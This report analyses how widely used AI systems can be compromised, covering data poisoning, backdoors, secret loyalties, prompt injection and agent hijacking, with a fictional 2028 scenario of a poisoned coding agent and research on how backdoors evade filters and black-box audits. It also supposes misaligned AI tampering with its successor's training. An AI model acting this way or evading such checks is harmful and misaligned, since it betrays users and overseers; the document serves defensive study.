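# Compromised AI systems in mass use: attacks by states and aggrieved groups, and how to prepare

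## What a compromised AI system is and why wide use changes the harm

An AI system is compromised when an insider or outsider, acting without authority, breaches its secrecy, corrupts its behaviour or makes it unavailable. Most of the systems worth attacking today are large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek. These programs learn patterns from vast amounts of text and then answer questions, write computer code or operate other software. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, but hundreds of millions of people and many public bodies use one. A spy, a saboteur or a person with a grievance who compromises one model can therefore reach many of the people and organisations that use it.

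A language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers by running text through the model and adjusting them after each error. Ordinary software follows instructions that one programmer wrote and another can read. Nobody wrote a language model's behaviour this way, and nobody can yet check it by reading the weights. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank IAPS, that an attacker who slips false examples into the training material can therefore change what the model learns to do without leaving an altered line of code for a scanner to find.

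### Secrecy, correct behaviour and availability

Security engineers sort the things they protect under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. For a language model, these include its weights, its training data and whatever its users type. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who uses prompt injection to extract personal information from a language model that an organisation has built into its own systems. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

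Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the system. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a military drone that passes every test and works normally in the field until its camera picks up a particular marking, and then fails to engage. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the marking that sets it off is the trigger. Availability means that the system works when people need it. An attacker can block access by flooding a data centre with so much traffic that real requests don't get through.

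Users notice an outage within minutes. A theft of model weights can stay hidden for months, and the owner cannot take the copy back. Tampering is even harder to catch, because a good backdoor stays inactive during the tests meant to reveal it. Banerjee and Aarne think the market looks after availability, since downtime costs the supplier revenue, but that confidentiality gets only partial attention and integrity gets too little from both companies and government. They seem too confident about availability for systems in mass use. A supplier that goes offline loses its own revenue but does not bear the losses of a hospital or tax office that depends on the service, so it will tend to spend less on preventing outages than its users would want.

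### Where an attacker can get in

The chain starts with training data. Data poisoning is the placing of material in that data to change how the finished model behaves. Outsiders can attempt it by publishing material online, because developers gather most of the text for a model's first and longest phase of training from the public internet. The attempt may fail if the developer's filters discard the material or the model learns nothing useful from it. In a shorter phase that follows, the developer uses smaller, mostly private datasets to shape how the model responds. Poisoning those usually takes an insider, although Banerjee and Aarne note a partial exception: where a company feeds users' ratings back into training, outsiders can coax the model into bad answers and then give those answers a thumbs-up.

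An attacker inside the developer's network may also copy the model's weights, which breaks confidentiality, or replace them with a doctored version, which breaks integrity. Developers save copies of the model throughout training and record how well each one performs, so they can spot clumsy changes that suddenly damage performance. A complete swap is more worrying. Banerjee and Aarne favour defending against it with a checksum, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file and that changes if even one number in the file changes. A matching checksum proves that the weights are the ones the developer signed, but not that the training data were clean.

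A model relies on other software to pass it requests, store its passwords and connect it to e-mail or databases. Much of that software comes from small projects, and thousands of firms install it without checking it closely. A break-in at one of these projects is a supply-chain attack, an attack on a component or supplier that reaches everyone who uses it. Many organisations also pay an inference provider, a firm that runs models on its own machines, to run the model for them. Whoever controls those machines can read the questions and alter the answers without changing the original model.

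Attackers can also target what the system reads while it works, such as web pages, calendar entries and incoming mail. They don't need access to any company, only a way to put text in front of the model. The danger is greater when the system is an agent, meaning that it acts through tools such as e-mail or a code editor, because a planted instruction can then lead to a harmful action as well as a bad answer. Someone with no computing skill can attack the buildings that house the system, including their cables, cooling and power supply.

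How far the damage spreads depends a good deal on where the attack enters the system. A poisoned message may affect one person's assistant, but a poisoned training set affects every copy of the model. That includes copies running offline on users' own machines, which would keep running if the developer's data centre lost power.

In all these cases, the target of the attack is an AI system. Kato and colleagues distinguish this from misuse, in which a malicious user turns an AI system that works as designed against someone else. The late 2026 intrusions into FBI and Agriculture Department systems may be an example of misuse. According to Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems*, American officials suspect that hackers linked to China used the automated break-in framework ARTEX, an accusation China rejects. An attack can also be both, as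 when an attacker hijacks an assistant and uses it against its own user.

### Who attacks, and what holds them back

State actors, meaning government agencies and groups that work for them, have the largest budgets and the widest range of motives. They may want to steal technology, prepare sabotage or gain an advantage on the battlefield. Banerjee and Aarne judge that they are the most likely to attack the integrity of AI systems, partly because of their record of attacking nuclear programmes and industrial controls. But being discovered damages a state's diplomatic relations and may provoke retaliation. Even a rich agency has a limited number of zero-days, software flaws unknown to the defender, and hesitates to use one on a lesser target. Gulf News relays a Financial Times report that models from Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Anthropic responded that the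 research organisation RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, so they reveal less about the company's defences than a test would.

Insiders already have the access that a foreign intelligence service would spend months trying to get. Some were recruited by such a service, while others act from conviction or a personal grudge. They know where monitoring is weak, and fear of prosecution is their main restraint. Banerjee and Aarne rate an insider attack as moderately likely and single out senior executives for scrutiny, because a chief executive can override a security control and explain unusual access as a business need.

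Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of main suspects because criminals want money, and corrupting a model takes skill and pays poorly compared with ransomware or data theft. Banerjee and Aarne do consider one scheme that might pay, in which an attacker biases a model that investment funds consult and trades ahead of its advice, but the attacker could not predict how far the funds would follow the model. Their argument holds for attacks on integrity but not for attacks on confidentiality or availability, because stolen weights and customer records have buyers, and a firm that cannot work without its AI service may pay to have it back.

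Aggrieved groups are people who act against AI systems because they believe AI has harmed them or that they have been shut out of decisions about it. They do not fit well into the usual lists of attackers. The closest types in *AI Integrity* are the insider with a grievance and the terrorist organisation, which Banerjee and Aarne expect to manage little beyond crude poisoning of public data. Neither type covers an artist who doctors her own pictures before posting them. Aggrieved groups seldom have money or inside access, so they use entry points open to anyone.

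Most opposition to AI is lawful. People sue, strike, petition, boycott products and object to planning applications for data centres, and only a few have turned to sabotage or violence. Calling these groups "disenfranchised" is contested. Strictly, the word means people without a vote, and most opponents of AI can vote; some are well-paid professionals. But a handful of companies often make the decisions they object to, and voting in a national election has little influence on those decisions. "Aggrieved" describes how people see their position and leaves open whether they are right.

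### How widely people use AI at work

In a Gallup survey for the second quarter of 2026, 52% of US workers reported using AI in their jobs, 30% frequently and 15% daily, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). In the same survey, 47% of employees said their organisation had adopted AI tools, up from 41% a quarter earlier. The 47% is a share of employees, not firms, so large employers count for more.

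AI use has also grown in government. According to Gallup figures published in Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, 43% of American public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year at the end of 2025, up from 17% in the second quarter of 2023. The share using it daily or several times a week rose from 10% to 21%. For federal employees alone, Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey by the accounting firm Ernst & Young in which 64% used AI daily or several times a week. In their executive summary, they report this as more than 60% using it daily, which the survey figure does not support. The gap between 21% and 64% is large. Gallup's respondents include state employees, and the two firms may have sampled differently, so it is prudent to treat 64% as the top of a range.

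People can use an AI system without depending on it. An office that drafts letters with a chatbot can go back to writing them without one, at least while its staff remember how. The figures also count only users, but the size of a failure depends just as much on how many separate systems those users rely on.

### One thousand organisations

Suppose that 1,000 organisations each run a separate AI system, and each system has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The number compromised each year then follows a binomial distribution, with a mean of 1,000 × 0.01, or 10, and a standard deviation of the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 3. In most years, between 7 and 13 would be compromised. More than 20 would be compromised in fewer than two years out of a thousand, and the chance of all 1,000 being compromised in the same year is effectively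 zero.

Now suppose all 1,000 rely on a single system with the same 1% chance. The expected number of victims is still 10 a year, but on average 99 years out of 100 have none and the other has 1,000. Such a system is a shared dependency, meaning that one failure reaches everyone who relies on it. A market with, say, ten systems of equal size falls between these extremes.

| Separate systems | Organisations on each | Expected victims a year | Standard deviation | Chance of any victim in a year | Chance that half or more fall in one year |
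|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 3.1 | over 99.9% | effectively zero |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 31.5 | 9.6% | about 1 in 40 million |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 99.5 | 1% | 1 in 100 |

Although the averages are equal, having 1,000 victims in one year probably does more than a hundred times the harm of having 10. When 10 organisations lose their systems, specialists can help them and competitors can take over some of their work. When 1,000 lose them on the same morning, they compete for the same few specialists, and their competitors are in the same trouble. The single system also has a 90% chance of going ten years without an incident, after which its users may think it is safer than it is.

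There is still a respectable case for concentration, because one large supplier can afford guards, auditors and security staff that 1,000 small organisations cannot. If it cuts the yearly chance of compromise from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of victims drops from 10 to 1, and the chance that all 1,000 are compromised together is 1 in 1,000. But attackers have reason to put far more effort into a system that gives them access to 1,000 organisations than into one that gives them access to a single organisation. A state that would never use a zero-day exploit on a provincial office might well use it on the supplier to all of them. Concentration helps on balance only if the supplier's defences grow faster than its attractiveness as a target.

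The example is simplified. Exposure is often partial, because a backdoor may act only against certain users and organisations on the same model may run different versions of it. A warning from the first victim can protect the others if it comes early enough, which is more likely with an outage than with a quiet theft. Recovery also varies. A supplier can restart a service in hours, but it may have to retrain a poisoned model, and nobody can make leaked records secret again. The independent case is also unrealistic, because organisations with separate AI systems tend to share operating systems, cloud providers and software libraries. The real risk lies between the top and bottom rows of the table.

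### How experts rate the danger

The record of attacks on AI systems is too short to replace the invented 1% with a measured rate. Expert judgement is the nearest substitute, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent effort to collect it. This was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds.

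The study divided the dangers of AI into 24 categories. One of them, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", covers flaws in AI systems, in the tools for building them and in hardware that lead to unauthorised access, data breaches or manipulated behaviour. This definition includes confidentiality and integrity but does not mention loss of service. Experts judged severity only in fields they said they knew, and 103 said they knew this one. For each risk, they considered the following five years and divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures.

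Attacks on AI systems were not among the five risks the panel rated most severe. Those were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and false information, with mean severities between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. Even with countermeasures in place, the panel gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, but put only five above 10%. Attacks on AI systems were not among those five, so their figure lies between 5% and 10%. The panel's estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was much higher, at 21% without new countermeasures and 12% with them, but that category covers people using AI as a weapon, not attacks on AI systems.

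The experts' vulnerability ratings are more directly relevant to shared dependency. They rated infrastructure providers, the firms that supply computing power, cloud services and data, as only minimally vulnerable to most risks, but attacks on AI systems were one of a few exceptions. They also rated finance and insurance as highly vulnerable to these attacks. For nearly all 24 risks, the experts assigned the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, while judging that users and the wider public bear most of the harm and can do little to prevent it.

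The percentages are very uncertain. Saeri and colleagues describe them as averages of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Their panel consists of specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than most people about the fields they chose. Earlier research found that such specialists give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with a proven record in forecasting do. Most of the panel (79%) came from Europe or North America. The taxonomy also assigns each risk to only one category, so if a state corrupts a popular chatbot to spread propaganda, an expert might count the damage under disinformation instead of attacks on AI systems. The rating for such attacks may therefore miss part of the harm they cause.

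## A poisoned coding model: a 2028 scenario and the experiments behind it

Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a story set in late 2028. Coding agents are as good as skilled software engineers and write about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers, who have spent years and billions of dollars breaking into software one system at a time, notice that a handful of agents now write most American code. Corrupting a single model would therefore weaken software across the economy.

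The officers trick engineers at a leading AI company into revealing their passwords, then maintain access to its internal network and learn what kinds of data its filters let through. They put large amounts of such data on public websites where programmers share code, and the company collects it to train its next coding agent. The agent writes sound code for most customers. When it detects signs that it is working on American software, it sometimes adds a subtle flaw, but rarely enough that the total number of flaws stays within the normal range for AI-written code.

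Within weeks, millions of engineers are using the agent, and banks, defence contractors and government agencies unknowingly release the flawed code. Chinese agencies use the flaws to take control of payment systems, military systems and industrial machinery. Researchers at the AI company don't discover the tampering for nine months. By then nobody can separate safe code from poisoned code, and the country has to rewrite years of infrastructure from scratch.

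The story is fiction, but researchers have tested several of its steps separately. The attacker has to get poisoned data into the training set and past the filters. The hidden behaviour has to survive the rest of training, escape notice in tests and appear only for the chosen victims. The attacker then has to exploit the flaws before anyone finds them. If each of these six steps independently had a 70% chance of success, the whole attack would succeed about 12% of the time. A state could try again with the next model, though, so low odds might not deter it.

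### Getting poison into the training data

Outsiders can try to poison pre-training, the long first phase of training, which uses text from the public internet. For years, researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an impractical amount to write.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on every size of model with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text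 as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. An attacker could probably place far more. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that someone could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of a typical pre-training dataset, more than 1,600 times the share that was enough here.

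However, the behaviour they implanted was much simpler than the one in the story. The model produced gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. In smaller experiments, they taught a model to switch from English to German, and used fine-tuning (a later, shorter round of training) to make models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Each time, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. But none of these behaviours required the model to write a working program with a plausible, exploitable mistake in it.

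More complicated behaviour seems to need more data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned several sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and alter its weights. One version learned to answer a fixed trigger with a fixed sentence after fewer than 900 examples. They also trained models to encourage users with extreme views to commit violence that would benefit a particular politician, while behaving normally with everyone else. That took about 60,000 conversations, and the behaviour still appeared in only about 70% of the test conversations designed to elicit it. Fine-tuning results can't be converted directly into a number of pre-training documents, but they suggest that 250 documents is closer to a minimum for the story's attack than to a realistic estimate.

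Results from small models may also fail to carry over to large ones. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model with 5 trillion parameters, roughly the size of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 according to public estimates. That is nearly 400 times larger than the largest model Souly and colleagues trained, and the models in Souly's experiments span only a 20-fold range in size. However, the trend so far favours the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models by Bowen and colleagues, in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones did. The largest of those models had 72 billion parameters, which is more than Souly's largest but still far below 5 trillion.

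An outsider also cannot choose what a developer selects for training. Banerjee and Aarne accept this and call poisoning from outside "spray and pray". In their story, the attackers get around this by breaking into the company and studying its filters. This makes the attack more likely to work, but also more expensive, easier to discover, and well beyond what a person with a public code repository could do.

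### Pliny and DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless state as fact that one person with a public code repository has already poisoned a widely used model. They write that in 2025 a researcher called Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in repositories that DeepSeek R1 trained on, and that this text let users bypass the model's safeguards.

The claim rests largely on *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post that Pliny co-wrote (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025). It describes a public collection of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, for more than 25 models. When a user referred to Pliny's work in a prompt, R1 dropped its restrictions, even without an internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 must have learned to do so from the collection during training.

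R1 may well have been trained on Pliny's collection, but the evidence doesn't establish that this caused the failure. A model can imitate a famous jailbreaker on request just because its training data included text about that person. A model with weak safeguards may also fail on many prompts unrelated to Pliny. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator do not report inspecting the training data or trying the same request without Pliny's name, which would have been an easy check. Their post also appears on the site of 0DIN, a company that advertises tools for finding such weaknesses.

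A similar case from the same weeks had a different explanation. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny got another Chinese model, Qwen 2.5-Max, to produce obscene lyrics using text planted online months earlier. Some observers called this data poisoning, but Vitaly Simonovich of the security firm Cato Networks classed it as indirect prompt injection because the model had found the text through its search tool. He added that the text could become poison if a later model trained on it.

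Even if Pliny's account of R1 is right, the case supports only the first step of the story. Someone who types a jailbreak wants the safeguards to fail, whereas the engineers in the story don't know that anything is wrong. The case is a reasonable warning that text from public repositories can influence a model, but it is poor evidence that attacks like the one in the story are already happening.

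### Getting past the filters

A filter has to be extremely accurate to stop an attack that needs so few documents. Banerjee and Aarne assume that their 5-trillion-parameter model is trained on 100 trillion tokens and that 250 poisoned documents would still be enough. If a filter catches 99.9% of the poisoned documents, the attacker would need to plant 250,000 for 250 to get through. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that this would take 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the training data. With the longer average document that Souly and colleagues report, it would take 420 million tokens, or 0.00042%.

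Both shares are tiny, but 250,000 documents with a common purpose are harder to publish unnoticed than 250. The calculation also assumes that the filter misses poisoned documents at random. If the filter detects what they have in common, it may catch all of them. Filtering has a drawback for the developer too, because every filter discards some good data. If it wrongly rejected 1% of 100 trillion tokens, the developer would lose a trillion tokens of usable text.

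Some poisoned training data is very hard to filter out. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used one model to write short, ordinary answers with a faint bias towards a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They removed answers that mentioned the target or openly favoured it, then trained other models on the rest, and those models still picked up the preference. In the main tests, none of the filters caught more than 6% of the poisoned samples, even when the researchers gave them a full description of the attack.

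As a comparison, the researchers removed a tenth of the samples at random and trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the rest. The model named Reagan in 80% of its answers to questions about its favourites. That figure fell only to 64% when the fully informed filter had screened the training data, and to 60% when another model had reworded every answer in the training data. The only clear success among the 11 defences was a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison, which eliminated a preference for Stalin in GPT-4.1 Mini but failed against the other three targets.

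This attack fits the scenario poorly because its strength depended on the share of poisoned samples, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned samples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, and in most of the experiments all the data were poisoned. No outsider could supply 40% of the text a leading company uses for pre-training, though an insider or a dishonest data supplier might manage it for one of the much smaller datasets used in fine-tuning. Draganov and colleagues also did not test coding. They implanted preferences, which may spread through word choice more easily than bad coding habits do.

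Banerjee and Aarne also worry about inductive backdoors, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. A model with an inductive backdoor learns both the trigger and the hidden behaviour by generalising from examples that contain neither. These backdoors can sometimes be detected, although Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for doing so. When Draganov and colleagues gave a model a description of the attack and asked it to filter two of Betley's datasets, the model removed every poisoned sample and almost nothing else. However, a developer would seldom have such a description in advance.

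Lamerton and Roger had some success detecting poison with less information. They asked a model to read 100 random samples from each of their training sets and rate how worrying each one was. Where 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the worst rating were poison. Where about 3% was poisoned, one of the three worst-rated samples was. But their poisoned conversations openly encouraged violence, which made them easier to spot than a subtle programming error would be. And at the concentration of poison in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, a random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly contain none.

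### Surviving the rest of training

Later training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, may weaken or remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching model on clean text and found that the backdoor slowly faded, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether any of their pre-training backdoors survive a realistic version of this later training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

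*Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024, is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour in order to correct it, could hide a backdoor instead of removing it, and backdoors were more persistent in larger models. But Hubinger and colleagues implanted their backdoors after pre-training, whereas the poison in the story enters during pre-training. Zhang and colleagues did implant backdoors during pre-training, and Souly and colleagues report that one of these, which made models produce gibberish, survived two common kinds of later training. However, Zhang and colleagues tested models only up to 7 billion parameters and gave the attacker control of 0.1% of the data.

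No single experiment here covers the whole path from a few hundred poisoned public documents to a finished commercial assistant. An insider would have a shorter route, because poison added near the end of training goes through less further training that could remove it. Banerjee and Aarne think developers may also check those late datasets less carefully, because developers expect attacks to come from the public internet.

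### Escaping notice in tests

Testers can examine a model from outside, by asking questions and reading the answers (black-box testing), or from inside, by analysing its weights and calculations (white-box testing). Black-box testing is cheaper and needs no special access, but it misses a backdoor unless the tester happens to supply the trigger.

Lamerton and Roger measured how much a tester needs to know to find a model's hidden loyalty. They tried five black-box techniques on their models, including direct questions and starting an answer for the model to complete. Testers never found the loyalty when they knew only that the model might have one, or when they also knew what kind of conversation triggered it. Once they knew which politician the model favoured, the best combination of technique and model exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts, and many combinations exposed nothing.

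Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model to look for bad behaviour, did no better until it had all the information. It then got the model to show the trained behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. But one of the untouched models gave similar-looking answers in 70% of conversations, so a positive result would not have proved tampering.

A tester could in principle try every combination of beneficiary and circumstance. Testing 100 possible beneficiaries in 100 possible circumstances, with the 20 conversations per combination that Lamerton and Roger used, would take 200,000 conversations, which a large company could afford. It is harder to write lists that include the right beneficiary and circumstance, because the attacker can choose ones that nobody thought of.

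Draganov and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Direct questions always raised suspicion about models with an ordinary pro-Reagan bias, but they also did so for 30% of clean models. The questions were much less effective on models that showed their bias only after a trigger.

White-box testing looks more promising. In work that Lamerton and Roger summarise, MacDiarmid and colleagues detected sleeper agents with simple probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Marks and colleagues recovered hidden objectives by breaking that activity down into parts people can interpret. In both cases the researchers had built the flawed models themselves, and nobody yet knows how well probes work on a model whose maker trained it to evade them. Lamerton and Roger used only black-box methods, so we can learn from their results what an outside auditor would probably miss, but little about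 what the developer could find.

### Acting only against the chosen victims

A backdoor that activates at the wrong time reveals itself. This rarely happened in the experiments, which favours the attacker. The backdoors in Lamerton and Roger's models stayed inactive in at least 97.5% of conversations that resembled the right circumstances but lacked the essential detail, and in at least 99% of those that involved the wrong politician. The models were this precise because their training included many examples in which they should behave well. When the researchers left those examples out of one model's training, the figures dropped to 78% and 81%.

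In the story, the trigger is broader than a phrase or a name. The agent has to recognise American software from clues such as comments and naming styles, and many projects elsewhere use the same conventions. Draganov and colleagues found some similar imprecision in a backdoor that made models favour Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan. General references to the United States also triggered it, though less strongly.

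Banerjee and Aarne anticipate the problem and suggest that the attackers could require a second clue that would be absent from the developer's tests, such as the name of a particular company. This would reduce false alarms, but it would also spare projects without that clue, so the attack would lose some of the economy-wide reach that made it attractive.

### Tampering with a finished model

An attacker who can change the weights directly doesn't need to poison any training data. Recent work suggests that careful changes can avoid the drop in performance that reveals clumsy ones.

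In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attacked a component that has begun to appear in open-weight models. It is a large table of stored values that the model looks up based on the words it is reading, with gates that control how much each value affects the answer. The researchers altered only this component. In a toy model that chose between five tools, the trigger produced the attacker's choice 96.6% of the time, while the model made that choice on 0.1% of matching inputs without the trigger. Restoring the original values or closing the gates cut the success rate to 0.32% or less, which confirmed that the attack worked through this component.

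They then changed 0.019% of the parameters in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a full-sized model, to make it answer harmful requests. It answered 47.8% of the requests in one standard set and 64.0% in another when the trigger was present, and at most 0.9% without it. The attacker needs permission to alter the weights, or must persuade people to download an altered copy. A developer or customer can stop the attack by using a tool from Fogel and colleagues to compare the file with a trusted original before the model loads. The comparison must include the memory, which some designs let companies distribute separately from the rest of the model.

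Customers often adapt a downloaded model to their own needs, which an attacker can also exploit. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, an attack on image-recognition models that stays inactive until the customer adapts the model in a particular way. The trigger worked 0.10% of the time before adaptation, no more often than in a clean model, and close to 99% of the time afterwards. Two of six published detection tools missed every poisoned model, and the other four missed most of them. The attack depends on the customer using the adaptation method the attacker expected, and security researchers have no record of it outside the laboratory.

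### Exploiting the flaws before anyone finds them

Programmers review code before they release it, and companies run tools that search for common security flaws. These checks are a serious obstacle for the attackers. They would catch obviously dangerous code, and reviewers can fix a flaw without suspecting a backdoor.

The attackers in the story rely on flaws that are hard to see, such as errors that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. Reviewers miss some of these flaws even when they are accidental. Review may also become more superficial as agents write more of the code. Banerjee and Aarne cite reports that AI already generates 25% to 30% of new code at major technology companies, and if that share reaches 95%, there may be too few people to read it all carefully. If companies ask an agent to review its own work, the backdoor may affect the review too. A model from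 another developer would be a better check.

Suppose an agent normally leaves a security flaw in 5% of tasks, and a backdoor raises this to 7% on American projects. Testers could compare two similar sets of tasks, one with American markers and one without. With about 2,200 tasks in each set, they would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the backdoor raised the rate to only 5.2%, they would need about 190,000 tasks in each set. The backdoor would then add a tenth as many flaws, but that would still be 20,000 across ten million such tasks. The test works only if the testers guess the right markers and can reliably recognise a flaw.

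The attackers would also have to search for their flaws, because they wouldn't automatically know which programs contain them, and much commercial code is private. Criminals or honest researchers may find the same flaws first, and a cluster of similar mistakes in one agent's work could lead investigators back to the model. The story's ending is therefore probably too bleak. Once the company knew what triggered the backdoor and what kind of errors it produced, engineers could search for those errors, starting with the most important systems. This would be slow and very expensive, but they probably wouldn't throw away everything written in nine months.

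### From poor performance to secret loyalty

The story's backdoor falls in the middle of a range of attacks that Banerjee and Aarne set out. The simplest is sabotage, which makes a model less capable or more expensive to run. The next is ideological bias, such as a consistent preference for the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and backdoors come after that. Sabotage and bias are fairly easy to detect because they affect the model's ordinary behaviour. Removing a bias is much harder than detecting it, since developers can seldom trace it to particular documents, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

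A secret loyalty is at the far end. It is a trained-in disposition to serve someone's interests without telling the model's users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two ways such a loyalty can be broad. It can operate in many circumstances, and it can leave the model free to choose what to do. The story's coding agent would be fairly broad in the first way, because it acts on any American project, but narrow in the second, because it only adds flaws. Lamerton and Roger's models were narrow in both ways.

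| Kind of tampering | Closest demonstration | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Souly and colleagues made models produce gibberish after a trigger | Not shown to survive realistic later training |
| Ideological bias | Draganov and colleagues implanted political and religious preferences in GPT-4.1 and other models | Needed a large share of the fine-tuning data |
| Backdoor | Fogel and colleagues made a full-sized model answer harmful requests | Needed access to the weights |
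| Narrow secret loyalty | Lamerton and Roger trained models to favour one politician | Worked less reliably outside the prepared test conversations |
| Broad secret loyalty | None in these experiments | Needs a model that can plan and conceal its aims |

The step to a broad loyalty is large. A commenter on *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a model which subtly favours someone, or imitates a known character, is very different from one that reasons strategically on a particular person's behalf. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time lacked the intelligence and independence to do this, but expected that to change soon.

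*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) cites a leading public model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a widely used model can give one person unusual influence over its answers. It would be a secret loyalty only if someone had caused the behaviour on purpose and concealed it, which the behaviour alone cannot establish.

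### Who would attempt it

The scenario fits a state, which Banerjee and Aarne think is the most likely attacker, because it combines a network break-in with months of patient work. They consider terrorist groups about as likely as insiders to try, but less likely than a state to succeed. They also list AI systems with aims their developers did not intend as possible attackers. Such a system might tamper with its successor's training to pass those aims on, especially at companies that use their models to build new ones. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models of the time could not do this, but might become able to in the near future.

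States and insiders may not remain separate threats for long. *How Much Should We Worry About Secretly Loyal AIs* forecasts that several states will have secret access to people inside the leading companies by the time AI systems can carry out AI research themselves. The experiments give states good reason to want that access, because an insider could poison the smaller datasets used late in training, where they could alter a large share of the data and the backdoor would have less further training to survive.

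Timing depends on what the attacker wants. *Secretly Loyal AIs* argues that an attacker would gain little by making a model like Claude Opus 4 secretly loyal, because the model could not do enough to help. A sensible attacker would wait for a model that could stage a coup, persuade people better than any human can, or make its successors loyal too. A state that only wants to weaken software has less reason to wait, since its backdoor becomes useful as soon as enough engineers accept an agent's code without checking it closely.

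## DeepSeek: relying on models built under another state's rules

The officers in the 2028 story have to break into an American company to corrupt its model, but a government doesn't have to break into a company under its own jurisdiction, because it writes the company's rules and can demand its records. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, made this a practical problem for other countries in January 2025, when it released DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable open-weight model. A foreign firm that adopts such a model takes on four separate risks, which public debate often treats as one.

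DeepSeek can collect what people type into its app, and the Chinese government can ask for it. Censorship can slant or block the model's answers. The model may also be easy to hijack, which would help criminals and third countries as much as China. Finally, the company or an intelligence agency may have hidden harmful behaviour in the model. Strictly speaking, censorship doesn't make a model compromised, because the model works as its maker intended, but customers outside China never agreed to the rules it follows.

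### The American government's test

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, so the results apply to the models and not to DeepSeek's app.

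The largest differences were in agent hijacking, CAISI's term for prompt injection against an agent. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading US models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and gave away passwords. In one test that TechRepublic describes, R1 tried to send out two-step login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for US models. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need five tries for a 90% chance of success against R1, and 57 against the US models.

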